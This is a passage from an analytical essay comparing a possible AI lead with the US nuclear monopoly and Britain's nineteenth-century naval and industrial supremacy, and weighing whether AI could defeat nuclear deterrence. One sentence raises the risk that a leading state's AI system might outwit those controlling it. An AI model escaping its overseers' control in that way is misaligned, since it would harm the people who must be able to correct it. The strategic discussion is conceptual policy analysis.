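2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The Soviet Union would have to let foreign inspectors in.
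3. The authority would take charge of the dangerous plants and license safer ones. The United States would release its technical information in stages.
4. Once the authority could ensure that no other country could build a bomb, the United States would get rid of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes this as a guarantee covering the entire stockpile.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and international control afterwards. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance of a bomb under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building one. Even after the last step of Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept an advantage, because its scientists would still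 have known how to make a bomb if the agreement broke down.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet diplomats said that fair negotiation was impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. They also objected to foreign control over Soviet industry. The veto mattered because most members of the United Nations were friendly to Washington. In December 1946, ten countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

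A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, added international inspection to their proposals in November 1946, after Americans had criticised its absence. But the Soviet bomb programme was already more than a year old, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which eventually did limit the spread of nuclear weapons, let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs.

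### Spies, uranium and bad forecasts

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed on some of the same secrets. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

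The Soviet government had a stolen bomb design but still had to build a nuclear industry. Under Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's longtime police chief, it mined uranium at home and in occupied Eastern Europe, and used prisoners to build reactors and processing plants. The first test came twenty months later than planned, and the government did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949.

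Some of the earliest American forecasts of a Soviet bomb were the most accurate. In April 1945 Truman's advisers told him that the Soviet Union might have a bomb within four years. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* mentions an estimate of four or five years, and the first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets could take as long as twenty years, largely because he believed they had little good uranium. Holloway writes that the test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

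The Americans overestimated their lead partly because they didn't know what Fuchs had stolen. A government with a lead in AI could easily make the same mistake, since it might not notice a theft either.

### A larger or longer monopoly

If the monopoly had lasted until 1953, the United States would have had 1,169 bombs, nearly seven times as many as in 1949, and would already have tested a hydrogen bomb. An attack on that scale might have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial power. The threat of such an attack would have been more frightening, but American leaders might not have used that threat much more.

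The Korean War is the best evidence for this. When it began in June 1950, the United States had almost 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while the Soviet Union had very few. The American advantage was far larger than during the Berlin blockade. Yet the United States fought for three years, suffered serious defeats and accepted a stalemate without using an atomic bomb. According to Holloway, Korea had few good targets, bombing China could widen the war, and America's allies strongly opposed using the bomb. Truman also did not want to use such a terrible weapon again. More bombs would not have removed most of these objections.

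American restraint doesn't show that every monopolist would be restrained. Stalin imposed communist rule on much of Eastern Europe, where his army was already in place. If he alone had possessed the bomb, he would have had much less reason to be careful further west. Fear of a ruthless monopolist is the main reason that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei want democracies to lead in AI.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

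An AI lead could be as short as the nuclear monopoly, or shorter. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's. A lead also might not be usable right away. Truman was told in 1947 that America's atomic bombs were unassembled, and the best AI model might similarly not yet be ready for military use.

Theft could end an AI lead faster than it helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviet Union then needed years to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a finished AI model can run it at once on chips they already own. The number of chips would still limit how many copies they could run, so chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium.

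It would also be harder to tell when an AI monopoly had begun or ended. In September 1949 American aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and Truman announced the news within weeks. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that there will be no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and that neither side is likely to know exactly when it has been reached. The leading state might rely on an advantage it had already lost, or a rival might panic over one that didn't exist.

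Governments ran the American and Soviet bomb programmes in strict secrecy, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, and some publish their models for anyone to download. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races at once, one between companies and one between the United States and China. He compares the race between the two countries with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers had the bomb.

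These differences would make a Baruch Plan for AI harder to enforce. Charles Ferguson considers reliable verification nearly impossible because software and training data are easy to hide or falsify. He is probably too pessimistic about the largest systems, which need huge data centres of specialised chips. Inspectors could count those chips, much as Acheson and Lilienthal wanted to control uranium. Smaller systems would be much harder to find.

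The most important difference in the leader's favour is that AI might improve itself. The American arsenal grew from 13 bombs to 170 in two years because engineers redesigned the bombs and fixed the factories, and the existing bombs could not speed up that work. An intelligence explosion, however, could turn a head start of months into a much longer one. Unlike a country with nuclear bombs, the leader in AI would also have to keep control of a system that might outwit it.

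An AI lead might also bring more obedience than the nuclear monopoly did. Truman had few choices between threatening to destroy cities and doing nothing. A state with much better AI could shut down a port's computers for a day, or offer valuable medicines and then withdraw them. These smaller threats are easier to believe because the state making them would risk little by carrying them out. But they are also easier to endure, so a rival might still refuse to give up anything it considered vital, as Stalin did with his bomb programme.

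In 1948, the Soviet Union could have overrun Western Europe, but it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with if attacked. Russia and China now have missiles that can reach American cities in about half an hour.

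## Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Because of those missiles, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely order Moscow or Beijing to disarm. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary by Goldstein and Salib (2025) from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world". If AGI does threaten deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect countries to take high risks to preserve it, whoever is ahead.

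North Korea shows that a small nuclear arsenal can protect a weak country from a much stronger one. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea's population is 7 percent the size of America's and its economy is minuscule. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and American pressure has not stopped it from building more. An AI boom that multiplied American output would widen an economic gap that already gives the United States little power over North Korea.

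### How countries protect their ability to retaliate

A second strike requires enough weapons to survive the attack, receive an order to fire and reach their targets. The United States divides its warheads among submarines, bombers and underground silos. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which drive between hiding places. The locations of the silos are well known, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit.

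A government can also fire its silo missiles before the attacking warheads arrive, so that the warheads hit empty silos. This policy is called launch on warning. Satellites detect the heat of the enemy's launch and radars confirm the missiles' path. Leaders then have perhaps ten minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false.

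The order to fire travels through a large network. Estimates of its size in the United States range from 150 to more than 250 separate systems. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that would pass on the authority to launch if an attack cut off the leadership. The Modern War Institute reports that Russia has apparently kept it.

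### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim, arguing in Situational Awareness that better sensors would find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. He writes that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He adds that superintelligence might discover something entirely new, such as a way to switch off all nuclear weapons remotely.

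He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as evidence that defences can work. Israel and its partners reported stopping 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. More than half were slow drones, and the defenders had expected the attack for days. Even with 99 percent stopped, about three would have got through, which would have been catastrophic if they had carried nuclear warheads.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more modest argument that requires neither superintelligence nor robots. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive to attempt. By the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering and paperwork could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. The country leading in AI could then afford several huge projects at once, including radar satellites over every ocean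 and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, took the opposing view in a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay and explained their reasoning at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear forces at once while the opponent did its best to prevent it.

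### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern ones are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could help find them by combining signals too faint to use alone, such as distant sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and surface wakes. Pimpale adds that satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.

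Pruet and colleagues imagine undersea sensing advancing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, it would then reach the level otherwise expected about fifty years after the last of America's next generation of missile submarines retires. Superconductors can make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors but need intense cooling, so one possible route they give is for AI to find materials that work at higher temperatures. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough.

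Even if someone built a much more sensitive magnetic detector, physics would limit the benefit. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector 1,000 times more sensitive would reach only ten times as far. The field also has to stand out from natural magnetic noise.

Searching the open ocean for a submarine would take a great many detectors. Suppose the submarine could be anywhere in 50 million square kilometres of water and an underwater drone could detect it from 5 kilometres away. Each drone would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area would take about 640,000 drones. No navy has nearly that many, but Aschenbrenner expects factories that can build billions of drones, and 640,000 would be a small fraction of that output. The leader would still have to power the drones, communicate with them through seawater and protect the ones near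 its rival's coast.

An attacker could save most of that effort by following submarines from port. Britain and France each normally keep only one missile submarine at sea, so there would be few to follow. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that the Soviet Union was slow to respond, but says the Americans never came close to being able to destroy its whole nuclear force.

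Defenders have many ways to make submarines harder to track. They can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or send out drones that imitate a submarine's signature. Russia and China can keep their submarines in home waters and guard them there. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested putting missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow. But a lake is much smaller than an ocean and would be easier to search from space.

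### Mobile launchers and silos

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks than submarines. Armies display their launchers at parades, which provides images for training the software that sorts satellite pictures. But the attacker also has to hit the truck, which may have moved since it was found.

Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction and a nuclear warhead would destroy it from 3 kilometres away. If the attacker's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, and covering that circle would take at least 44 warheads. If the missile takes 10 minutes, 5 might be enough. AI that tracked the launcher until the last moment could reduce the number to one. But a launcher that drove twice as fast would quadruple the number, and a dozen cheap decoys would give the attacker a dozen more targets. Other simple countermeasures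 include hanging nets over roads, or moving only at night and under cloud.

Silos can't move, and missiles have become much more accurate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that this was making nuclear forces much more vulnerable. They estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017. Firing two warheads at each silo would raise the chance to 96 percent if their failures were independent. Attacking 300 silos this way would take 600 warheads and leave about 12 silos intact.

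Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads, which produce much less fallout. Drawing on Lieber and Press, Pimpale estimates that a future disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and thinks this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. This may overstate the attacker's prospects, since the low figure assumes that the strike works and nobody retaliates.

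### Command networks and cyberattacks

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken a country's command network, and the hardest to assess. Malicious software might blind warning satellites or delay an order. This could give the attacker time to find the country's weapons, though it would not destroy them. Such an attack might also defeat launch on warning, which is already under pressure from short flight times. Pimpale notes that missiles fired from a nearby submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

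The attacker would need to gain hidden access to some of the world's best-protected networks and keep it until the day of the attack. If the other side discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a strike was coming. Fearon expects governments to disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and to use printed tables of random codes. They could also load a missile's targets before launch so that it needed no further instructions. These measures would make the weapons harder to hack but also harder to call back.

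### Missile defence and its cost

A national missile defence has less than half an hour to spot a launch, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, which move at about 20 times the speed of sound. America's interceptors for long-range missiles have succeeded in just over half of roughly twenty tests. According to Winter-Levy, the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

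AI could improve the software that predicts a missile's path, and perhaps the interceptors too. But it would need data about decoys to learn to recognise them, and rivals could hide their best decoys or stage misleading tests. They could also switch to missiles that manoeuvre in flight.

Pimpale's main argument is about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defending side will run out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the missile builder will run out first, but that would take a hundredfold reduction. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would make the two equally expensive, and decoys would still be cheaper than either. Interceptors in orbit have a further disadvantage because most of them are over the wrong part of the world when a missile takes off.

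Even a tenfold cost reduction is uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. Cutting both by 90 percent would reduce total costs by only about 45 to 60 percent. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale thinks this is possible because many aerospace parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them.

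A perfect shield against missiles would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route. Fearon suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, perhaps hidden among illegal drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo for attacking coasts, partly out of concern about American missile defences. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy bombers on their airfields. Fearon cites the attack as evidence that smuggling works. The attack also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, since small drones destroyed part of a nuclear power's retaliatory force.

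### Whether the defender could adapt in time

Fearon complains that the debate resembles a game in which one player keeps inventing new rules. Whenever someone proposes a countermeasure, someone else imagines an AI that can overcome it, up to an AI that controls the minds of enemy officers. If AI could do that, he says, nuclear weapons might not even be among the world's five worst problems. His objection is reasonable, but it also applies to anyone who assumes that a countermeasure will always be found.

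It matters more whether the leader can exploit a new ability before its rival adapts. Satellites, ocean sensors and interceptors take years to build, and rivals would notice them being built. Rivals could respond without equally good AI by using nets and decoys, which are old technology. The greater danger is software that locates hidden weapons using data the leader already has. Winter-Levy admits that a rival might never learn of such a breakthrough, so it would have no particular reason to change its habits. He expects politics, bureaucracy and the need for testing to slow the leader down even then.

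AI will also help countries hide their nuclear forces. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that it could act as a "fog of war machine", flooding an enemy's sensors with false signals. He also claims that combining all the data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any possible computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. An attacker could not be sure it had seen through every deception, because a successful one would look exactly like a real target.

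### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has 600 nuclear warheads. A first strike that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave six. If the attacker's defences had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, which leaves about a 47 percent chance that at least one would get through.

| Share of the 600 destroyed | Warheads left | Chance that at least one gets through if defences stop 90% | Chance if defences stop 99% |
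|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 95% | 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 99% | 6 | 47% | 6% |

If six warheads were launched, the defences would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.8 percent to leave only a 1 percent chance that any got through.

These figures assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely. Warheads travel in groups, so missing one submarine could leave dozens of warheads intact. Interceptors share software, so one flaw could disable all of them, as a timing error did to the Patriot battery at Dhahran.

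Suppose the strike destroys every warhead nine times out of ten, but one time in ten the enemy has fooled the sensors and 60 warheads survive. The strike still destroys 99 percent on average. Suppose also that the defences rely on the same sensors, so they stop only half the warheads in that bad case, although they average 90 percent overall. The chance of any warhead getting through is then 10 percent, compared with 47 percent if the failures were independent. But about 30 warheads would land in the bad case, which raises the average number landing from 0.6 to 3. An attacker that assumed independence would therefore underestimate its chance of escaping unharmed, but would also greatly underestimate the damage if any warheads got through.

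The attacker would not know either percentage in advance. To be 95 percent confident that an interceptor fails less than 1 percent of the time, engineers would need about 300 successful tests in a row, under conditions as hard as a real attack. Nobody can test the whole first strike even once. Fearon thinks the strike would require thousands of uncertain steps, so not even AGI could reliably estimate its chances of success. If 1,000 steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of working and all were essential, the plan would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Backup weapons would improve those odds, but planners would still have to guess by how much.

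Some strategists reply that an attacker needn't prevent all retaliation. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists think the difference would matter little to a president deciding whether to attack. In a war that already seemed certain to go nuclear, however, it might matter a great deal. The danger is therefore greatest in a crisis, when each government fears that the other will strike first.

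### What a rival believes

A rival may respond to the possibility of a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) stresses that deterrence depends on what the adversary perceives, and that AI is hard to judge because it is secret and complex. In 2006 Lieber and Press calculated that a surprise American attack had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. Russian planners could not dismiss that result just because the United States did not intend to attack. According to ScienceBlog, RAND researchers made a similar point about AI in 2018, warning that a country might want a first-strike capability only for bargaining, but its rival could never be sure of that.

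A frightened government can make its forces harder to disarm by making them quicker to fire. It can adopt launch on warning, give more officers the authority to launch, or automate part of the launch process. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear powers to use AI more dangerously if they have less trust in their ability to strike back. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Some governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means.

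Small changes in these procedures could add up over time. If the chance of an accidental launch is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one over fifty years is about 5 percent. If new procedures raise the annual chance to 1 percent, the fifty-year chance is about 39 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, but a leading state could make its own cities less safe by appearing to seek a first-strike capability, even if it never built one that worked.

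### Coercion without an attack

Pimpale thinks a country able to disarm its rivals would have enormous bargaining power even if it never attacked. It could threaten war over almost anything, and the other side would know who would win. This seems right if both governments believed the capability was real. But a leader with a secret method could not easily prove that it worked, because the rival would learn from a demonstration what to fix.

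If the rival could still retaliate, a crisis would work more like an auction, which Fearon describes as each side bidding with the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run. Partial defences would let the leading state run a greater risk. Suppose its president would accept an expected loss of one city to get his way. He could tolerate a 5 percent risk of a war that would destroy 20 cities, or a 50 percent risk if defences reduced the damage to 2 cities. But a government fighting for its survival might accept almost any risk, so the leading state would gain most in disputes that its rival cared about less.

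The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits this fairly well. The United States had many times more long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. But President Kennedy feared that even a few surviving Soviet weapons could destroy American cities. He promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Historians still disagree about how much American superiority affected the outcome.

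AI could also strengthen pressure short of war, but Winter-Levy calls the record of cyberattacks, propaganda and sanctions against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States cannot make Russia give up anything it considers essential.

Dominance below the nuclear threshold would still change world politics. The leader could defeat any country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, and could probably set the rules for trade and technology across much of the world. But nearly half of humanity lives in the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. The leader could not force its rules on the other eight, and several of them could protect smaller neighbours, so it would have hegemony over only part of the world and primacy over the rest. Countries without nuclear weapons would also have a strong reason to acquire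 some.

Winning a series of limited wars with AI might also be less safe than it looked. Political scientists have long argued that nuclear deterrence can encourage smaller wars, because each side trusts the other not to escalate. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* contends that this trust is misplaced, since even low-level fighting between nuclear powers raises the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion. A leader that took this approach would run that risk in each war.

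### Arsenals and trends

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the following stockpiles for January 2025, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The last column shows roughly how many warheads would remain after a strike that destroyed 99 percent of them.

| Country | Warheads | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 43 |
| United States | 3,700 | 37 |
| China | 600 | 6 |
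| France | 290 | 3 |
| Britain | 225 | 2 |
| India | 180 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 2 |
| Israel | 90 | 1 |
| North Korea | 50 | Less than 1 |

An AI leader would find it much easier to threaten the smaller arsenals than Russia's. But the number of warheads is only a rough guide to how vulnerable an arsenal is, because Britain's are on submarines and most of China's were in storage, separate from their missiles.

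China is expanding its nuclear arsenal fastest. Its stockpile grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025, and it has built more than 300 new silos. The Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. A strike that destroyed 99 percent of 1,000 warheads would leave 10, and a defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping each one would let at least one through about 65 percent of the time. China began this expansion before AI was a central military concern, and American missile defences and precision weapons already gave it reasons to want more warheads that could survive a first strike.

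The United States and Russia still have nearly 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026. The Irregular Warfare Center says the old system of arms control has "largely collapsed". The two countries last inspected each other's nuclear bases in 2020, so each government now relies more on its own satellites and spies to judge what the other could do.

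## How Britain gained and lost industrial and naval supremacy

A country that led in AI but could not overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons might end up roughly where Britain was in the nineteenth century. Britain industrialised first and had the strongest navy. It could defeat almost any weak state with a coastline, but it could not give orders to France, Russia or Germany. The White House's economists, who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, focus mainly on how the early industrialisers pulled ahead, but Britain later lost its lead.

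### The size of the lead

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced 2.9 percent of world GDP in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820, 9.1 percent in 1870 and 8.3 percent in 1913. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated shares of world manufacturing. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* prints matching figures for 1750 to 1900, and Bairoch's 1982 article also covers 1830 and 1913.

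| Percent of world manufacturing | Britain | United States | Germany | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 |

Even at its peak, Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output. Its share of manufacturing was much larger because most people elsewhere still farmed. Its share of the newest industries was larger still, about two-thirds around 1860.

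Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* gives a different series, apparently the League of Nations' estimates of 1945, in which Britain's share falls from 31.8 percent in 1870 to 14.0 percent in 1913. The two series are close for 1913 but differ for earlier years, probably because Bairoch counted more of the goods that Asian craftsmen made by hand. Britain lost about two-fifths of its peak share by Bairoch's figures and more than half by the League's.

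Manufacturing output per person grew in Britain between 1880 and 1913, but more slowly than in Germany or the United States. On Bairoch's index, which Macmillan also prints, it rose from 87 to 115 in Britain, from 25 to 85 in Germany and from 38 to 126 in the United States.

### Checking the eightfold rise

Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that Britain's share of world GDP grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He says a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent of world output. His argument depends on the leader having more than half of world output, since otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

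The footnotes to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* show that the British figure is a share of world output, which rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. For the United States, Davidson multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying its 25 percent share by eight would give 200 percent. This takes the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73 percent of the total. Switching from share to ratio makes little difference to the British figure, because the two are almost the same for a small economy. Britain's rise from 1 to 8 percent of the world multiplied its ratio by 8.6.

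The dates are a bigger problem, because 1500 was more than 250 years before James Watt patented his steam engine. By Maddison's figures, Britain's output grew by a factor of about 3.4 relative to the rest of the world's between 1700 and 1870. The same increase would take the United States to about 53 percent of world output. The increase from 1820 to 1870 alone would take it to only about 38 percent. So the British precedent supports Davidson's conclusion only if a good deal of pre-industrial growth counts as part of the Industrial Revolution.

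Inventions may not explain all of the later rise either. Clark (2006), in *What made Britannia great?*, compared wages in England, Ireland and the Netherlands and concluded that most of the new technology helped Britain's competitors as much as Britain. For example, a Dutch family could buy cheap cotton cloth even if no one in the Netherlands owned a spinning machine. Clark attributes Britain's growing industrial and military power between 1740 and 1850 to its unusually fast population growth. This may go too far, since importing cloth doesn't enable a country to build a steam fleet. Even if Clark is right, one country could still gain a large lead from AI. The closest AI equivalent to population growth is growth in the number of chips, and a country that owned most of the chips could gain most of the power even if everyone had the same models.

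### How industry and the fleet supported each other

A sailing warship could stay at sea for months, but a steam battleship had to keep refuelling. HMS Royal Sovereign, completed in 1892, could travel about 4,700 nautical miles at a slow 10 knots, just over half the distance from England to Singapore through the Suez Canal. A navy fighting far from home therefore needed coaling stations. Britain had them at Gibraltar, Malta, Aden, Singapore and many other ports.

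Merchant ships took Welsh coal out to these stations and came home with grain, cotton or wool. Carrying cargo both ways made British shipping cheaper. The merchant fleet also gave shipyards steady work between naval orders, which let them build warships faster and more cheaply than foreign yards could.

Russia lacked such a network when it sent its Baltic fleet some 18,000 miles to fight Japan in 1904. Britain was Japan's ally, and British ports would not supply the Russian ships. The fleet depended on German colliers and often took on coal in open anchorages, with sacks piled on the decks. The Japanese destroyed it at Tsushima in May 1905 with a fleet whose four battleships were all built in Britain.

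Telegraph cables let London move its ships within hours of hearing about a threat. British companies owned well over half of the world's undersea cables in 1900, partly because Britain controlled the Malayan trade in gutta-percha, the natural latex that insulated the cables. The navy protected these cables and could attack other countries' cables. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send many messages by radio or over foreign lines, where British codebreakers could read them.

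The same telegraph cables carried prices and payments, which helped make London the centre of world finance. Its banks financed much of the world's trade, and its underwriters insured both British and foreign ships. Income from shipping, insurance and foreign investments paid for imports. The large pool of savings at home let the government borrow for its fleet at low interest.

These arrangements also gave the navy more to defend. By 1913 Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat, so losing control of the sea could have meant hunger within months. An AI leader could also depend heavily on imports. Britain at least mined its own coal and built its own engines, but the United States depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make most of its best chips, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

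### The Two-Power Standard

The Naval Defence Act of 1889 committed Britain to having at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then France's and Russia's. It provided about £20 million over four years for 70 ships, including ten battleships. Ministers hoped a programme this large would persuade other countries to stop competing, but France and Russia responded by building about twelve battleships between them. Britain answered with a still larger programme. The prime minister, William Gladstone, thought the spending was madness and resigned in 1894.

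British naval spending roughly tripled between 1889 and 1914, to about £50 million a year. Britain could afford this, since it was only around 2 percent of national income. But the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to match the two next-largest navies combined, became harder to meet as more countries industrialised.

Bairoch's figures show how far the economic basis for Britain's naval supremacy had eroded. In 1860 Britain made 19.9 percent of the world's manufactured goods, more than the 15.1 percent made by the next two Western powers combined. By 1880 it made about as much as the next two together. In 1900 it made half as much as the United States and Germany combined, and by 1913 less than a third as much. Britain could still outbuild France and Russia in 1900, but they were no longer its most important rivals.

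Britain coped mostly by reducing the number of countries it might have to fight. It stopped planning for a war with the United States, made an alliance with Japan in 1902, and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. It also hoped for help from its dominions. Canada's prime minister proposed spending $35 million on three battleships for the Royal Navy, but the Canadian Senate rejected the bill in May 1913. By then the Admiralty had given up the Two-Power Standard and was aiming for 60 percent more modern battleships than Germany alone.

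### HMS Dreadnought

Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four. Steam turbines gave it a top speed of 21 knots, about 3 knots faster than older battleships, so it could choose the range at which it fought. Portsmouth Dockyard built it in little more than a year. Sailors soon used its name for every ship of the type and called earlier battleships "pre-dreadnoughts".

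Britain had about twice as many of those older ships as Germany. Suppose it had 40 and Germany had 20, and that one dreadnought was worth three of them. If each country then built ten dreadnoughts, Britain would have the equivalent of 70 old ships and Germany 50, and a lead of two to one would have shrunk to 1.4 to one. If the old ships were worthless against the new type, the two fleets would be equal. Critics at the time similarly complained that the Admiralty had thrown away its own advantage.

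Admiral John Fisher had good reason to push the dreadnought design through. The American and Japanese navies were already planning ships with more big guns, and an Italian engineer had published the idea in 1903. Britain's old fleet was going to lose its value anyway, and because Britain had the fastest shipyards, it would do best by starting first. Germany stopped to redesign its own battleships and did not commission its first dreadnought until October 1909. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which was too narrow for the new ships, and finished the work only in the summer of 1914.

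Even so, the new type made it easier for Germany to compete. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a fleet that, though smaller than Britain's, was strong enough that Britain would lose too many ships defeating it to face a third power afterwards. Germany had passed laws for a larger navy in 1898 and 1900, and another in 1908 raised the building rate to four large ships a year. Some Germans feared that Britain would attack before the fleet was ready. In Britain, a public scare in 1909 led the government to order eight dreadnoughts in a single year, and the taxes it proposed to pay for them and for old-age pensions caused a constitutional crisis.

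Britain won this race, with nearly 30 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) when war began in August 1914. Germany, which was also paying for one of Europe's largest armies, had fewer than 20. But the race had pushed Britain towards France and tied most of its fleet to the North Sea. The new battleships also did little against submarines, which nearly cut off Britain's supplies in the spring of 1917. In 1922 Britain signed a treaty allowing the United States as many battleships as Britain had, because it could not afford to outbuild a much larger economy.

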